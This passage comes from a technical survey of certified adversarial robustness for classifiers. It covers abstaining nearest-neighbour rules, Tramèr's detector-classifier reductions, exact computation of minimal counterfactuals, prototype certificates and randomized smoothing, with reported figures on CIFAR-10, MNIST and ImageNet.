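A rule that refused everything would make no errors under attack, so the theorem needs a companion result about unaltered inputs. Suppose that N balls of radius τ/2 contain all but a share δ of unaltered inputs, and that each ball has a probability of at least β. Any two points in the same ball are at most τ apart, so one training example per ball is essentially enough to answer everything inside it. Balcan and colleagues show that (1/β)·ln(N/γ) training examples will put at least one in every ball with probability at least 1 − γ. For 100 balls that each hold 1% of inputs, about 760 examples give a 95% chance of refusing no unaltered input in the balls.

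Inputs that don't form clusters can need far more data. A second theorem uses the doubling dimension, a number d such that doubling a ball's radius multiplies the probability inside it by at most 2^d. If the whole data set is ten times as wide as τ, the theorem requires about 4,000 examples when d is 2, and about 400 trillion when d is 10, to guarantee a 95% chance that every natural input has a neighbour within τ.

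Robustness thus calls for many features, while coverage calls for data that occupy only a small part of the feature space. These requirements are compatible because images may have 512 features each and still fall into a few tight clusters. Training can encourage this clustering.

### Setting the two distances

The simplest way to set τ is to decide what share of unaltered inputs the classifier may refuse. The owner takes a sample of such inputs, measures how far each is from its nearest training example, and sets τ so that the chosen share of the distances exceeds it. According to the earlier version of the paper, the refusal rate can jump when τ changes only slightly, as it will if many inputs have similar distances.

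Balcan and colleagues also adapt Chow's rule. They add the error rate under attack to c times the refusal rate on natural inputs and look for the τ that minimizes the total. With c = ½, a designer would accept up to two more percentage points of refusals to remove one point of error.

The best τ depends on the data as well as on c. In a worked example, each class occupies a line segment of length D, the gap r between the segments is much larger than D, and there are m training examples per class. The best threshold is then of order (D/m)·log(crm/D). It shrinks as m grows because natural inputs have closer neighbours. If c is small enough, the best threshold is zero, and the classifier should refuse everything.

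For data that arrive in batches, Balcan and colleagues use an algorithm that starts with equal weight on every threshold, raises the weight of those that would have done well on each batch, and draws the next threshold at random according to the weights. Over T batches, its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed threshold by roughly √T, so the average excess per batch tends towards zero. The defender must be able to score every threshold after each batch, which requires true labels and a way to simulate the attacker. The proof covers only τ. In the experiments, they tried a grid of values for both settings, and they leave a theory of tuning the two together to later work.

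### Measured refusal rates

They tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with 512 features from a mid-sized network trained by contrastive learning, which pulls the features of related images together and pushes others apart. Related images share a label in the supervised version and are altered copies of one image in the self-supervised version, where the network sees no labels. The attacker had one random line per test. The figures below are percentages of all test images, and the column of correct labels is what remains after refusals and errors.

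| Features | τ | σ | Refused, unaltered | Wrong, unaltered | Correct, unaltered | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 3.0 | 0 | 2.2 | 15.4 | 82.4 | 40.7 |
| Self-supervised | 3.0 | 2.7 | 12.9 | 7.2 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| Self-supervised | 3.0 | 3.0 | 33.4 | 1.1 | 65.5 | 1.2 |
| Self-supervised | 2.0 | 2.0 | 49.9 | 2.1 | 48.0 | 3.1 |
| Supervised | 3.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 94.3 | 60.5 |
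| Supervised | 2.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 94.3 | 33.4 |
| Supervised | 3.0 | 3.0 | 10.6 | 1.9 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Supervised | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 92.6 | 4.8 |

A linear classifier on the supervised features labelled 94.4% of unaltered images correctly, but none under attack. The setting in the last row loses less than two percentage points of correct answers and cuts the error under attack to 4.8%. The loss is much larger when the features are trained without labels. The self-supervised setting with the lowest sum of refusals and errors under attack (σ = 2.7) still refuses 12.9% of unaltered images.

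Most of the robustness comes from the deletions. With supervised features, τ = 3.0 and no deletions, the attacker succeeded on 60.5% of images. By the bound for a single line, the attacker has almost no chance unless a wrong-class training example lies within about 3.1, so nearly all of these images must have had one that close. Raising σ to 3.0 removes conflicting examples and reduces the error to 2.8%, but it also leaves holes in the training set, and the classifier refuses natural inputs that fall into them.

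In this experiment the attacker changed the features directly rather than the images. The figures therefore show that the rule works against the attacker in the theorem, but not that it would stop an attack on pixels.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr considers the more common attacker, who can perturb an input by at most ε. He uses "detector" to mean a classifier that may refuse to answer. A detector is robust at an input if it labels the unaltered input correctly and, for every change up to ε, either gives the correct label or refuses. Refusing an unaltered input counts as an error, so a detector cannot be robust by refusing everything.

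His first theorem turns a detector that is robust at ε into a classifier that always answers and is robust at ε/2:

1. Run the detector. If it gives a label, use it.
2. If it refuses, search all inputs within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to a point x̂. The search from x̂ is sure to find something, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Whatever it finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, and so at most ε from x. The detector is robust within that distance, so any input it accepts there must have the correct label.

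Suppose inputs are points on a line, and the detector accepts those within 0.2 of 0 as dogs, accepts those within 0.2 of 2 as cats, and refuses everything in between. It is robust at 0 for changes up to 1.6. If an attacker moves a dog from 0 to 0.8, the detector refuses it. The new classifier searches between 0 and 1.6, where the only accepted inputs are dogs, so it labels the input "dog".

The constructed classifier is at least as accurate as the detector on unaltered inputs and needs no more training data. It may be too slow to use, though, because there is no known efficient way to search every input within a given distance when the model is a neural network. Tramèr compares the argument to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

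### Turning a classifier into a detector

The second theorem goes the other way and converts a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε. The detector runs the classifier, then searches within ε/2 of the input for any point the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it refuses to answer. Otherwise it gives the classifier's label.

Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε to x̂ and gets a wrong label from this detector. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to every input within ε/2 of x̂, including the point halfway between x and x̂. But the halfway point is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is robust and gives the correct label. This is a contradiction, so the attack must fail.

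Tramèr states this theorem for any distance, but the argument needs a point halfway between two inputs. Such a point always exists for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances on continuous features, but it may not exist when a form has whole-number fields. For example, if the attacker can add one dependant to a loan application, no application lies halfway between the original and the altered one.

Building a detector this way lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The detector refuses any unaltered input if the classifier gives a different label to some point within ε/2 of it, so it correctly labels only the inputs at which the classifier was robust. Tramèr puts the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra training data at about 79% for ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. A detector built from that classifier would be robust to changes of 8/255 on the same 79% of images, but it would also label only 79% of unaltered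 images correctly.

The search is unnecessary when a certificate is available. With 1-NN, the detector can refuse whenever the certificate from the margin bound is below ε/2. This detector is fast, but it refuses some inputs needlessly because the bound is conservative. Robust accuracies measured for 1-NN also apply to a detector at twice the distance.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the first theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. He worked out the robust accuracy implied for each detector at its attack size ε, and compared it with that of the best always-answering classifier he knew of at ε/2. Where a paper gave only error rates, he subtracted the rates of errors on unaltered inputs, refusals of unaltered inputs and missed attacks from 100%. This can count one failure several times, so the claimed robust accuracy may have been higher than his figure.

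Twelve of the 14 implied a classifier better than any then known. Miller and colleagues (2019) claimed that their detector had 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 changes of 2.9. If that were true, the theorem would imply a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known figure was 30%. Raghuram and colleagues (2021) claimed at least 74% on handwritten digits for ℓ2 changes of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker allowed changes that large can often replace the digit outright.

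The excess ranged from 2 to 74 percentage points across all the comparisons, which include some detectors on two data sets. For three of the twelve it was below 10 points. Roth and colleagues (2019) and Jha and colleagues (2019) claimed less for their detectors than the best classifiers achieved. The comparison figures are from 2022 or earlier, so better classifiers may since have closed some of the smaller gaps.

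The theorem alone does not refute these detectors, because a very slow classifier with record robustness could exist. Tramèr doubts them because he also thinks extra computing time is unlikely to make a classifier more robust. Existing methods seem to lack data more than computing power, since adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but fails on new ones. He thinks the detectors appeared robust because most of the papers tested them only against fixed attacks, not adaptive attacks designed to defeat them. Later attacks broke many of the detectors completely.

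The robustness of a certified defence cannot be overstated in this way, and the certified results closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At double those budgets, the classifier reached 33% and the detector 32%.

### What the defender has to know

Without the option to refuse, Tramèr's classifier keeps half its protection, while Balcan and colleagues' classifier loses all of it. What the defenders know explains only part of this difference. Balcan and colleagues' defender does not know the subspace, while Tramèr's knows a fixed attack distance, ε, but does not need to. Instead of searching within ε/2, the classifier can look for the nearest input that the detector accepts. The original input is accepted and at most ε/2 away, so the nearest accepted input is no further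 than that, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

The defender needs to know the measure of distance, which determines where an altered input could have come from, but doesn't necessarily need a limit on that distance. Suppose the defender in the random-line model knew the line. They could compare inputs only in the other 511 directions, so movement of any length along the line would make no difference. If the classes were still separate in those directions, the classifier could answer every input safely. Refusal becomes necessary because the defender has to choose the classifier without knowing the line.

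Applying Tramèr's first construction to the thresholded rule gives plain 1-NN, because the nearest accepted input, in straight-line distance between features, always lies in the ball around the nearest training example. The construction therefore needs no slow search here. Against an attacker who can move the features only a limited ℓ2 distance, plain 1-NN keeps at least half of the thresholded rule's protection. But against the random line, Balcan and colleagues measured roughly 0% robust accuracy for plain 1-NN.

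Refusing to answer at most doubles the size of the change a classifier can withstand when the changes are small and measured by a known distance. It can help far more against an attack of unknown form, but only if the attacker cannot choose the direction.

### The price of refusing, and arbitrary inputs

Both approaches lose some performance on ordinary inputs. Lowering τ turns some answers into refusals and changes no other label, so it can only reduce errors under attack and increase refusals of natural inputs. The same holds for any classifier that starts refusing inputs it used to answer. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah et al., 2021) proves that abstaining trades performance on unaltered inputs for robustness. This loss depends on how many natural inputs fall where the classifier refuses, and it can be close to zero if the classes form tight clusters with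 empty space between them.

Tramèr's first theorem also extends to detectors the trade-offs already proved for ordinary classifiers. On some tasks, every classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some distance ε. Every detector with the same clean accuracy must then do just as badly at 2ε, so refusing to answer can at most double the distance at which the trade-off appears. (Tramèr's text has ε/2 in place of 2ε, but the theorem supports only 2ε.)

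All of these guarantees restrict the attacker to changes within a set distance or a random subspace. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser et al., 2020) allows arbitrary test inputs, but as Balcan and colleagues describe the result, the learning algorithm receives those inputs in advance, without their labels. That could suit a lender who decides a month's applications together and can compare the whole batch with past cases before choosing which ones to leave unclassified. It would suit a self-driving car less well, because the car has to label each sign as it comes.

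## Calculating the smallest change that alters a decision

An auditor examining one decision may want to know the exact size of the smallest change that would alter it. A guarantee against every change below a certain size gives only a lower bound. For 1-NN with straight-line distance, a computer can find the exact figure efficiently. With a different distance, more neighbours or another kind of classifier, the same calculation can take too long to be practical.

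### One problem with two names

Barceló and colleagues look for the closest counterfactual to an input x, which Yang and colleagues call an optimal adversarial example. It is the nearest input with a different label, that is, the y that minimises ‖x − y‖ subject to f(y) ≠ f(x), where f(x) is the label the classifier gives x. Any algorithm that finds the closest counterfactual therefore also finds the best attack, and any proof that one is hard to compute applies to the other.

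The formula does not include the true label, although that label determines whether a change is advice to a loan applicant or an attack. The two uses also differ when the classifier is already wrong. An applicant refused by mistake still wants to know what would reverse the decision, but an attacker who wants an error already has one. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) therefore sets the smallest adversarial change to zero for any misclassified input.

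An applicant may prefer a slightly more distant counterfactual that they can act on, such as one that doesn't require a change in age. An auditor who wants to vouch for a decision needs proof that no closer counterfactual exists. Anyone can check a proposed counterfactual by running the classifier on it, and a valid one gives an upper limit on the robustness radius, but ruling out everything closer is usually harder.

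### The boundary between two examples

Suppose a 1-NN classifier has only two training examples, one of the right class at (0, 1) and one of the wrong class at (3, 0), and the input is at (0, 0). The boundary between the two labels is the straight line of points equally far from both examples. With more features, it is a flat surface.

The distance from the input to the boundary is (b² − a²)/(2D), where a is the distance from the input to the right-class example, b is the distance from the input to the wrong-class example, and D is the distance between the two examples. Here a is 1, b is 3 and D is √10, so the distance to the boundary is (9 − 1)/(2√10), or about 1.26. The closest point on the boundary is (1.2, −0.4), which is about 1.84 from each example.

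The margin bound guarantees only half the difference between a and b, which is 1. The exact distance is always the margin bound multiplied by (a + b)/D. By the triangle inequality, D is at most a + b, so the exact distance is never smaller than the bound. It can be many times larger when the two examples are much closer to each other than to the input.

Limits on the features can increase the distance further. If neither feature may be negative, (1.2, −0.4) is not a possible input, and the attacker has to move to (1.33, 0) instead. Voráček and Hein apply this to images, whose colour values must stay between 0 and 1.

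### More training examples

If we drop that limit and add another right-class example at (2, −1), the point (1.2, −0.4) no longer works for the attacker, because it is only 1 away from the new example. The attacker must reach a point that is at least as close to (3, 0) as to both right-class examples. The closest such point to the input is (1.5, 0.5), about 1.58 away. The margin bound is still 1.

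In general, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a wrong-class example.
2. Find the point closest to the input that is at least as close to this example as to every right-class example.
3. Repeat for every other wrong-class example, and take the smallest distance.

Step 2 minimises a squared distance subject to one linear condition for each right-class example. This is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve efficiently. Each wrong-class example needs its own program because the attacker can approach any of them, and the regions around them do not generally combine into a shape that a single set of linear conditions could describe.

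Voráček and Hein avoid most of these programs by comparing examples in pairs. In the example above, the input is 1.26 from the boundary between (3, 0) and (0, 1) and 1.41 from the boundary between (3, 0) and (2, −1). The attacker must cross both, so the true distance is at least 1.41. If this lower bound is larger than the smallest successful change found so far, the computer can skip the program for that wrong-class example. The bound is exact if the closest point on one pair's boundary also satisfies all the other conditions.

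In a test on handwritten digits, the method used 4,000 learned prototypes in place of the training examples. Each image could have required solving 3,600 quadratic programs, but about a third of the correctly classified images needed none, and the others needed 1.77 on average. Calculating the exact smallest change took about half a second per image.

### More neighbours

A larger k makes the search much harder. To win a seven-neighbour vote between two classes, the attacker must move the input until four wrong-class examples are closer to it than all but three of the right-class ones. Each choice of the four and the three gives a separate quadratic program. With 1,000 examples in each class, there are about 7 × 10¹⁸ choices, compared with 1,000 for 1-NN.

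Barceló and colleagues prove that the running time is n^O(k) for n training examples and ℓ2 distance, so the exponent grows with k. This is polynomial time for any fixed k, which usually counts as efficient, but the algorithm is of little practical use when k is 7. They also show that this growth is probably unavoidable, by converting a well-known hard problem, finding k people in a network who all know one another, into a search for a counterfactual. A method whose exponent did not grow with k would solve that problem much faster than most computer scientists believe possible.

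This conflicts with the theorems for overlapping classes, which make k-NN robust by letting k grow with the training set. The formula gave 147 neighbours for 500 shellfish. An exhaustive search over sets of that size is infeasible, so the classifier may be more robust, but nobody can compute how robust it is for a particular input. Pruning the data and then using 1-NN avoids the conflict. The quick certificate from two distances also works for any k, though it may greatly understate the smallest change that would alter the decision.

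### The choice of distance

The calculation depends on the boundary between two examples being flat, which is true for ℓ2 but not for most other distances. The ℓ1 distance, for example, adds up the changes to all the features. Suppose a feature is 0 in the input, 9 in the right-class example and 10 in the wrong-class one. Raising it from 0 to 9 brings the input closer to both examples equally, and only the step from 9 to 10 favours the wrong class. An attacker therefore gains nothing from raising this feature unless the change is larger than 9.

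Choosing which features to change is then like packing a knapsack, where each item has a weight and a value and must be packed whole or left out. Barceló and colleagues use this resemblance to prove that finding the closest counterfactual under ℓ1 is NP-complete, even for 1-NN with a single training example in each class. (An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose solutions are easy to check.) With squared straight-line distances, every unit of change in a feature shifts the comparison by the same amount, so there is no all-or-nothing choice.

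The problem is also NP-complete for yes-or-no features under the Hamming distance, which counts the features that differ. Many forms consist mostly of yes-or-no features.

The classifier and the attacker can use different distances. Voráček and Hein work out the difficulty of the exact calculation for each combination of distances when the classifier uses the single nearest prototype. In the table, "hard" means NP-hard.

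| Distance used by the classifier | Change measured in ℓ1 | Change measured in ℓ2 | Change measured in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | hard | hard | efficient |
| ℓ2 | efficient | efficient | efficient |
| ℓ∞ | hard | hard | hard |

All three distances are easy to explain to an auditor, but only a classifier that uses ℓ2 allows exact answers about attacks measured by any of the three.

### Thirteen pixels

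NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and moderate examples can be manageable. Barceló and colleagues trained a 1-NN classifier on black-and-white images of the digits 4 and 9, with 784 pixels each. For one image correctly labelled as a 4, the closest counterfactual differed in 13 pixels, and the counterfactual's nearest training example was a 9. They describe those pixels as key differences in the digit's structure. The altered image is an adversarial example if a person still sees a 4, but if the person also sees a 9, the classifier was right to change its answer.

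They ran their experiments on a 2020 laptop with general-purpose solvers and k = 1. They report that computing even the NP-hard explanations took under two minutes with hundreds of features and thousands of training examples, but they conclude only that up to a thousand examples is practical. The full set of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images. One of their methods adds a condition for every pair of examples from different classes, so two classes of 500 examples each produce 250,000 conditions.

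Barceló and colleagues present the 13 pixels as information that a list of neighbours cannot provide. They object to calling k-NN self-explanatory because the neighbours may have too many features to take in, and because the list does not show which features mattered. This argument seems stronger for tables than for pictures, since most people can compare two handwritten digits at a glance but not two rows of 784 numbers. But a glance at the digits would not have picked out those 13 pixels.

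### Features that settle the label

An auditor can also ask which of an input's feature values are enough to fix the label, whatever the other values are. Barceló and colleagues call such a set a sufficient reason. One of their examples has three yes-or-no features and works like a lender's rule that approves applicants who have a job and either a home or a guarantor. If an applicant has none of the three, having no job is sufficient for refusal. Having neither a home nor a guarantor is also sufficient, but neither of those two facts is enough by itself.

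A sufficient reason is also a security guarantee. If having no job is sufficient for a loan to be refused, an applicant who cannot fake having one cannot get the loan by lying about the home or the guarantor. A sufficient reason protects against any change to the other features as long as the features in the reason stay fixed, whereas a robustness radius protects against limited changes to all the features together.

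For 1-NN with ℓ1 or Hamming distance, a simple test can check a proposed set of features. The test takes each training example whose label differs from the input's, replaces its values for the features in the set with the input's values, and classifies the resulting hybrid. If every hybrid gets the same label as the input, the set is sufficient. Testing the hybrids is enough because, if any input with those feature values is closer to a training example than to its rivals, that example's hybrid is too.

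When a set of features can be checked efficiently, a computer can start with all the features and remove them one at a time, keeping a feature only if the set would not be sufficient without it. In the loan example, this might end with "no job" or with "no home and no guarantor", depending on the order of removal. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard for every distance that Barceló and colleagues consider. For three or more neighbours with ℓ1 or Hamming distance, even checking a proposed set is hard. An auditor may therefore get a correct explanation that is longer than necessary and have no practical way to find out whether a shorter one exists.

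### Trees, ensembles and neural networks

The exact calculation is easiest for a single decision tree. Each endpoint accepts a range of values for each feature. The smallest change that reaches a given endpoint moves every feature that is outside its range just past the nearest cut-off and leaves the rest alone. An auditor can do this by hand for a tree with eight endpoints.

Suppose a lender approves applicants who are over 20 and have an income of at least 5,000. A 19-year-old with an income of 4,900 must change both entries to be approved, and the size of that change depends on how much income is treated as equal to one year of age. A nearest-neighbour classifier already sets this ratio through the distance measure it uses to classify. A decision tree doesn't use a distance measure, so the auditor has to choose one.

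Many practical systems add up the outputs of several trees. Yang and colleagues point out that the number of regions to search can grow exponentially with the number of trees. Ten trees with eight endpoints each have about a billion combinations, although many of these are contradictory. Finding the exact smallest change is NP-hard for such ensembles. An ensemble can therefore be hard to audit even when each of its trees is readable.

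For large ensembles and for k-NN with larger k, Yang and colleagues search only the regions that contain nearby training examples with other labels. The adversarial examples this finds are real, so the distance to the closest one is an upper limit on the robustness radius, but a closer one may lie in a region they did not search.

The smallest change is even harder to calculate for neural networks. According to Voráček and Hein, exact calculation is feasible only for relatively small networks. For larger ones, researchers usually use a certificate to get a lower bound and an attack to get an upper bound, and the gap between the two can be wide.

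### Robustly trained trees

A tree can also be trained for robustness. Ordinary training chooses cut-offs that separate the unmodified training examples, while robust training counts an example as an error if the attacker could push it to the wrong side.

This can reduce accuracy on clean inputs. In the earlier example with inputs at 0, 1 and 10, a one-question tree with its cut-off at 0.5 matches the Bayes classifier. Moving the cut-off to 5 gives the r-optimal classifier, which mislabels the inputs at 1.

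The loss of accuracy is harder to isolate on real data. *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) gives figures from earlier work for ensembles of robustly trained trees. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 for pixel values between 0 and 1, clean accuracy was 97.32% and robust accuracy was 87.54%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, they were 41.54% and 25.31%.

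The image comparison includes no ordinarily trained ensemble, so it does not show how much robust training reduced accuracy. On MNIST the reduction was at most 2.68 percentage points, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. On CIFAR-10 the low clean accuracy could come from robust training, from the difficulty of classifying photographs with tests on single pixels, or from both.

### Certificates for learned prototypes

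Saralajew and colleagues prove that the margin bound also holds when a classifier compares inputs with learned prototypes instead of training examples. The classifier already measures the distances to the prototypes to choose a label, so the certificate needs only one more step of arithmetic. Their classifier certified the entire CIFAR-10 test set in about 15 seconds, the time one neural-network method took to certify a single image.

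The bound also holds for distances that ignore some directions, such as a learned distance that gives an irrelevant feature no weight. The certificate then covers only changes measured by that distance, and may guarantee little about ordinary ℓ2 or ℓ∞ changes.

Training the prototypes minimises (d₊ − d₋)/(d₊ + d₋), where d₊ is the distance from a training example to the closest prototype of the right class and d₋ is the distance to the closest prototype of any other class. This quantity is negative when the classifier is right. Lowering it moves right-class prototypes closer to the example and others further away, which tends to enlarge the margin.

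The training objective strongly affects robustness. Saralajew and colleagues also tested a version that turns distances into probabilities and trains the prototypes to give the right label a high probability, much as in the last layer of a neural network. Its clean accuracy on MNIST was 98.30%, compared with 96.34% for the version trained on distances. Under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, its accuracy fell to zero, while the version trained on distances had a proven accuracy of 79.42%. Both classifiers compare inputs with labelled prototypes by distance, so, as with histograms, a readable rule was not enough to make a classifier robust.

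### How much the exact calculation adds

The quick certificate can greatly understate a classifier's robustness. Saralajew and colleagues could certify a robust accuracy of only 34.4% for one of their prototype classifiers on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. Voráček and Hein calculated the exact figure for the same classifier as 67.1%, almost twice as high.

Voráček and Hein then trained prototypes to maximise their sharper lower bound directly. They capped the margin counted for each training image so that a few very safe images could not make up for many fragile ones. On the test images, the resulting classifier had an average margin bound of 0.39 and an average exact distance of 1.99. Their quick pairwise bound, which included the limits on pixel values, averaged 1.96, so an auditor who can't run the exact calculation would lose very little by using it.

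The table compares several classifiers on MNIST at a budget of 1.58. The lower and upper limits are equal for prototypes and 1-NN because the calculation is exact.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Proven robust accuracy (%) | Upper limit on robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, Voráček and Hein | 97.3 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| Prototypes, Saralajew and colleagues | 95.8 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
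| 1-NN | 96.9 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Neural network (GloRob) | 97.0 | 62.8 | 81.9 |
| Neural network (OrthConv) | 98.1 | 61.0 | 75.5 |

The prototypes have the highest proven accuracy, at 73.0%, but they may not be the most robust. GloRob's true figure is between 62.8% and 81.9%, so it may well be higher. The prototypes' definite advantage is that their figure is known exactly.

They also do much better than 1-NN with only 4,000 stored points. However, a learned prototype is not a past case, so an auditor can look at it but has no case file to check whether its label was correct.

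The result also depends on how the attack is measured. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, Voráček and Hein certify 78.68% robust accuracy for prototypes that use ℓ∞ distance, while the best networks in their comparison reach about 93%. Prototypes that use ℓ2 distance do better against several kinds of attack at once. Their exact robust accuracy was 85.8% when the attacker could choose between an ℓ1 change of 1, an ℓ2 change of 0.3 and an ℓ∞ change of 0.1. A network trained for this purpose had a proven robust accuracy of 79.2% and an upper limit of 87.6%.

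Saralajew and colleagues also reject any input whose certificate is no larger than the attack budget. This threshold is twice the one that Tramèr's construction requires. Any accepted input is then too far from the decision boundary for an attacker within the budget to have moved it across. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST, the rule also rejects about 20% of unaltered images.

### Prototypes behind a neural network

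Pixel distance works much less well on photographs. The ℓ2 prototype classifier of Saralajew and colleagues had a clean accuracy of only 48.6% on CIFAR-10. Voráček and Hein therefore replaced pixel distance with LPIPS, which compares the features a fixed neural network computes for two images and matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does.

Clean accuracy rose to 80.3%, and certified robust accuracy was 40.5% for changes within a set LPIPS distance. A network that other researchers had trained against LPIPS attacks had 71.6% clean accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 9.8% under attack. Part of the improvement came from excluding impossible inputs. LPIPS features are never negative and have a fixed overall length at each position, so many points near an image's features do not correspond to any image.

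The same classifier had almost no protection against ordinary pixel attacks. Its accuracy was 49% with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 2% at 4/255, and zero at the usual 8/255. These results are consistent with the certificate, because a tiny change to the pixels can be a large change in LPIPS distance. An auditor who reads "certified robust" needs to know which distance the certificate uses.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, try to extend the guarantee from features to pixels. They prove that if any change near an input changes the network's features by at most L times as much, and the prototype classifier tolerates feature changes up to ε, then the whole system tolerates input changes up to ε/L. For example, if the classifier tolerates a feature change of 2 and L is 4, the input can change by 0.5 without altering the decision.

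L is difficult to establish. Khan and colleagues add random noise to training images and penalise the network whenever the features move more than the chosen L allows. This takes less computation than adversarial training, but random noise can easily miss the direction an attacker would choose. With 784 pixels, a random change has only about 1/28 of its length along any particular direction. A network could stretch changes in one direction by a factor of 28 and not respond to changes in any other, and random changes would still, on average, keep about their original length. Khan and colleagues therefore call their robustness empirical, not certified.

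Prototypes with the limit on the network were the most robust of three final classifiers, each tested with and without the limit. On MNIST, this combination kept about 52.9% accuracy under a strong gradient attack with a budget of 0.20, while every model without the limit essentially collapsed. Voráček and Hein's pixel prototypes have a proven accuracy of 78.68% at the larger ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. If both budgets use the same pixel scale, the simpler pixel prototypes are more robust on handwritten digits.

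## Guarantees that come from counting votes

Randomised smoothing certifies a neural network by having it label many noisy copies of one input and counting the votes for each label. The guarantee depends only on these counts, so it doesn't require a bound on how much the network can amplify a small change in its input.

### A vote among noisy copies

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the standard procedure. The system makes a noisy copy of the image by adding to each colour value a random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

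1. The network labels a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100. The most common label becomes the candidate.
2. The network labels a larger batch of fresh copies, and the system counts the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, the system calculates p, a lower confidence bound on the share of all possible noisy copies that would get the candidate label. At the usual 99.9% confidence, p exceeds the true share at most once in 1,000 cases.
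4. If p is above 1/2, the system gives the label with a certified ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it refuses.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that has a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 when p is 0.5, about 1.28 when p is 0.9 and about 2.33 when p is 0.99. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is therefore about 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.16 for p = 0.99. The bound p is always lower than the observed share. If 900 of 1,000 copies vote for the candidate, p is about 0.87 and the radius is 0.56. The system refuses if the candidate gets fewer than 550 votes.

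The guarantee works because a change to the input moves every noisy copy by the same amount. If the change is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds of copies mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues prove that a change of length r lowers the candidate's share from p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. So the share stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). A vote among nearest neighbours lacks this guarantee, since one small change to the input can replace most of the neighbours.

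The certificate describes the result of an unlimited vote, but a real system takes a new, finite sample for each input. If σ is 0.5 and the true share is 90%, the certified radius is 0.64. A change of length 0.6 is inside that radius but may cut the share to 53%, and a system that counts 1,000 copies would then usually refuse to answer. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can force refusals this way. A stricter certificate could require the share to stay above 60%, which would reduce the radius to 0.51 by the same formula.

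### The cap on a unanimous vote

Even a unanimous vote does not prove that every possible copy would get the same label. If all n copies agree, p is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error, here 0.001. For 1,000 copies, p is 0.9931, so the radius cannot exceed 2.46σ, or 1.23 when σ is 0.5. With the same σ, the cap is 1.60 for 10,000 copies and 1.91 for 100,000. A hundred times as much computing raises the cap by only about 55%.

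Most votes are not unanimous, and for these a small sample also reduces the guaranteed radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimates that the average reduction is 1.64z/√n of the radius that unlimited votes would give, where n is the number of copies and z is about 3.09 at 99.9% confidence. The reduction is 16% for 1,000 copies and 5% for 10,000. The estimate assumes that the winner's true share of the vote is at least about 0.7.

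More votes also reduce refusals, because a narrower majority is then enough. The candidate needs 55% of 1,000 votes but only about 51.6% of 10,000. Cohen and colleagues measured refusals for a procedure that needs less computation and gives a label without a radius. With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it refused 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

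### More noise and less accuracy

A larger σ raises the cap proportionally, but the network then has to recognise noisier images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for the same CIFAR-10 classifier at three noise levels, with 10,000 copies per image. The classifier first cleans each copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. In the table, certified accuracy is the percentage of images that get the right label with at least the stated radius, so a refusal counts as a failure. The caps follow from the formula for a unanimous vote.

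| σ | Cap on the radius | Certified at 0 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 28.58 | 11.22 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 3.20 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 19.34 | 10.30 | 4.89 |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers accuracy at radius 0 by almost 39 percentage points, but it lets the classifier certify a few images at radii that classifiers with smaller σ cannot reach.

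Sun and colleagues try to reduce this trade-off by letting a second network choose σ for each image. An attacker might alter the image to change that choice, so the system also takes a smoothed vote on σ and certifies the smaller of the two votes' radii. An auditor therefore has to check both votes. After further training of the classifier, certified accuracy was 70.53% at radius 0, 45.27% at 0.5 and 6.65% at 2.0. The method certifies some images across this whole range, but a fixed σ of 0.25 still does better at small radii.

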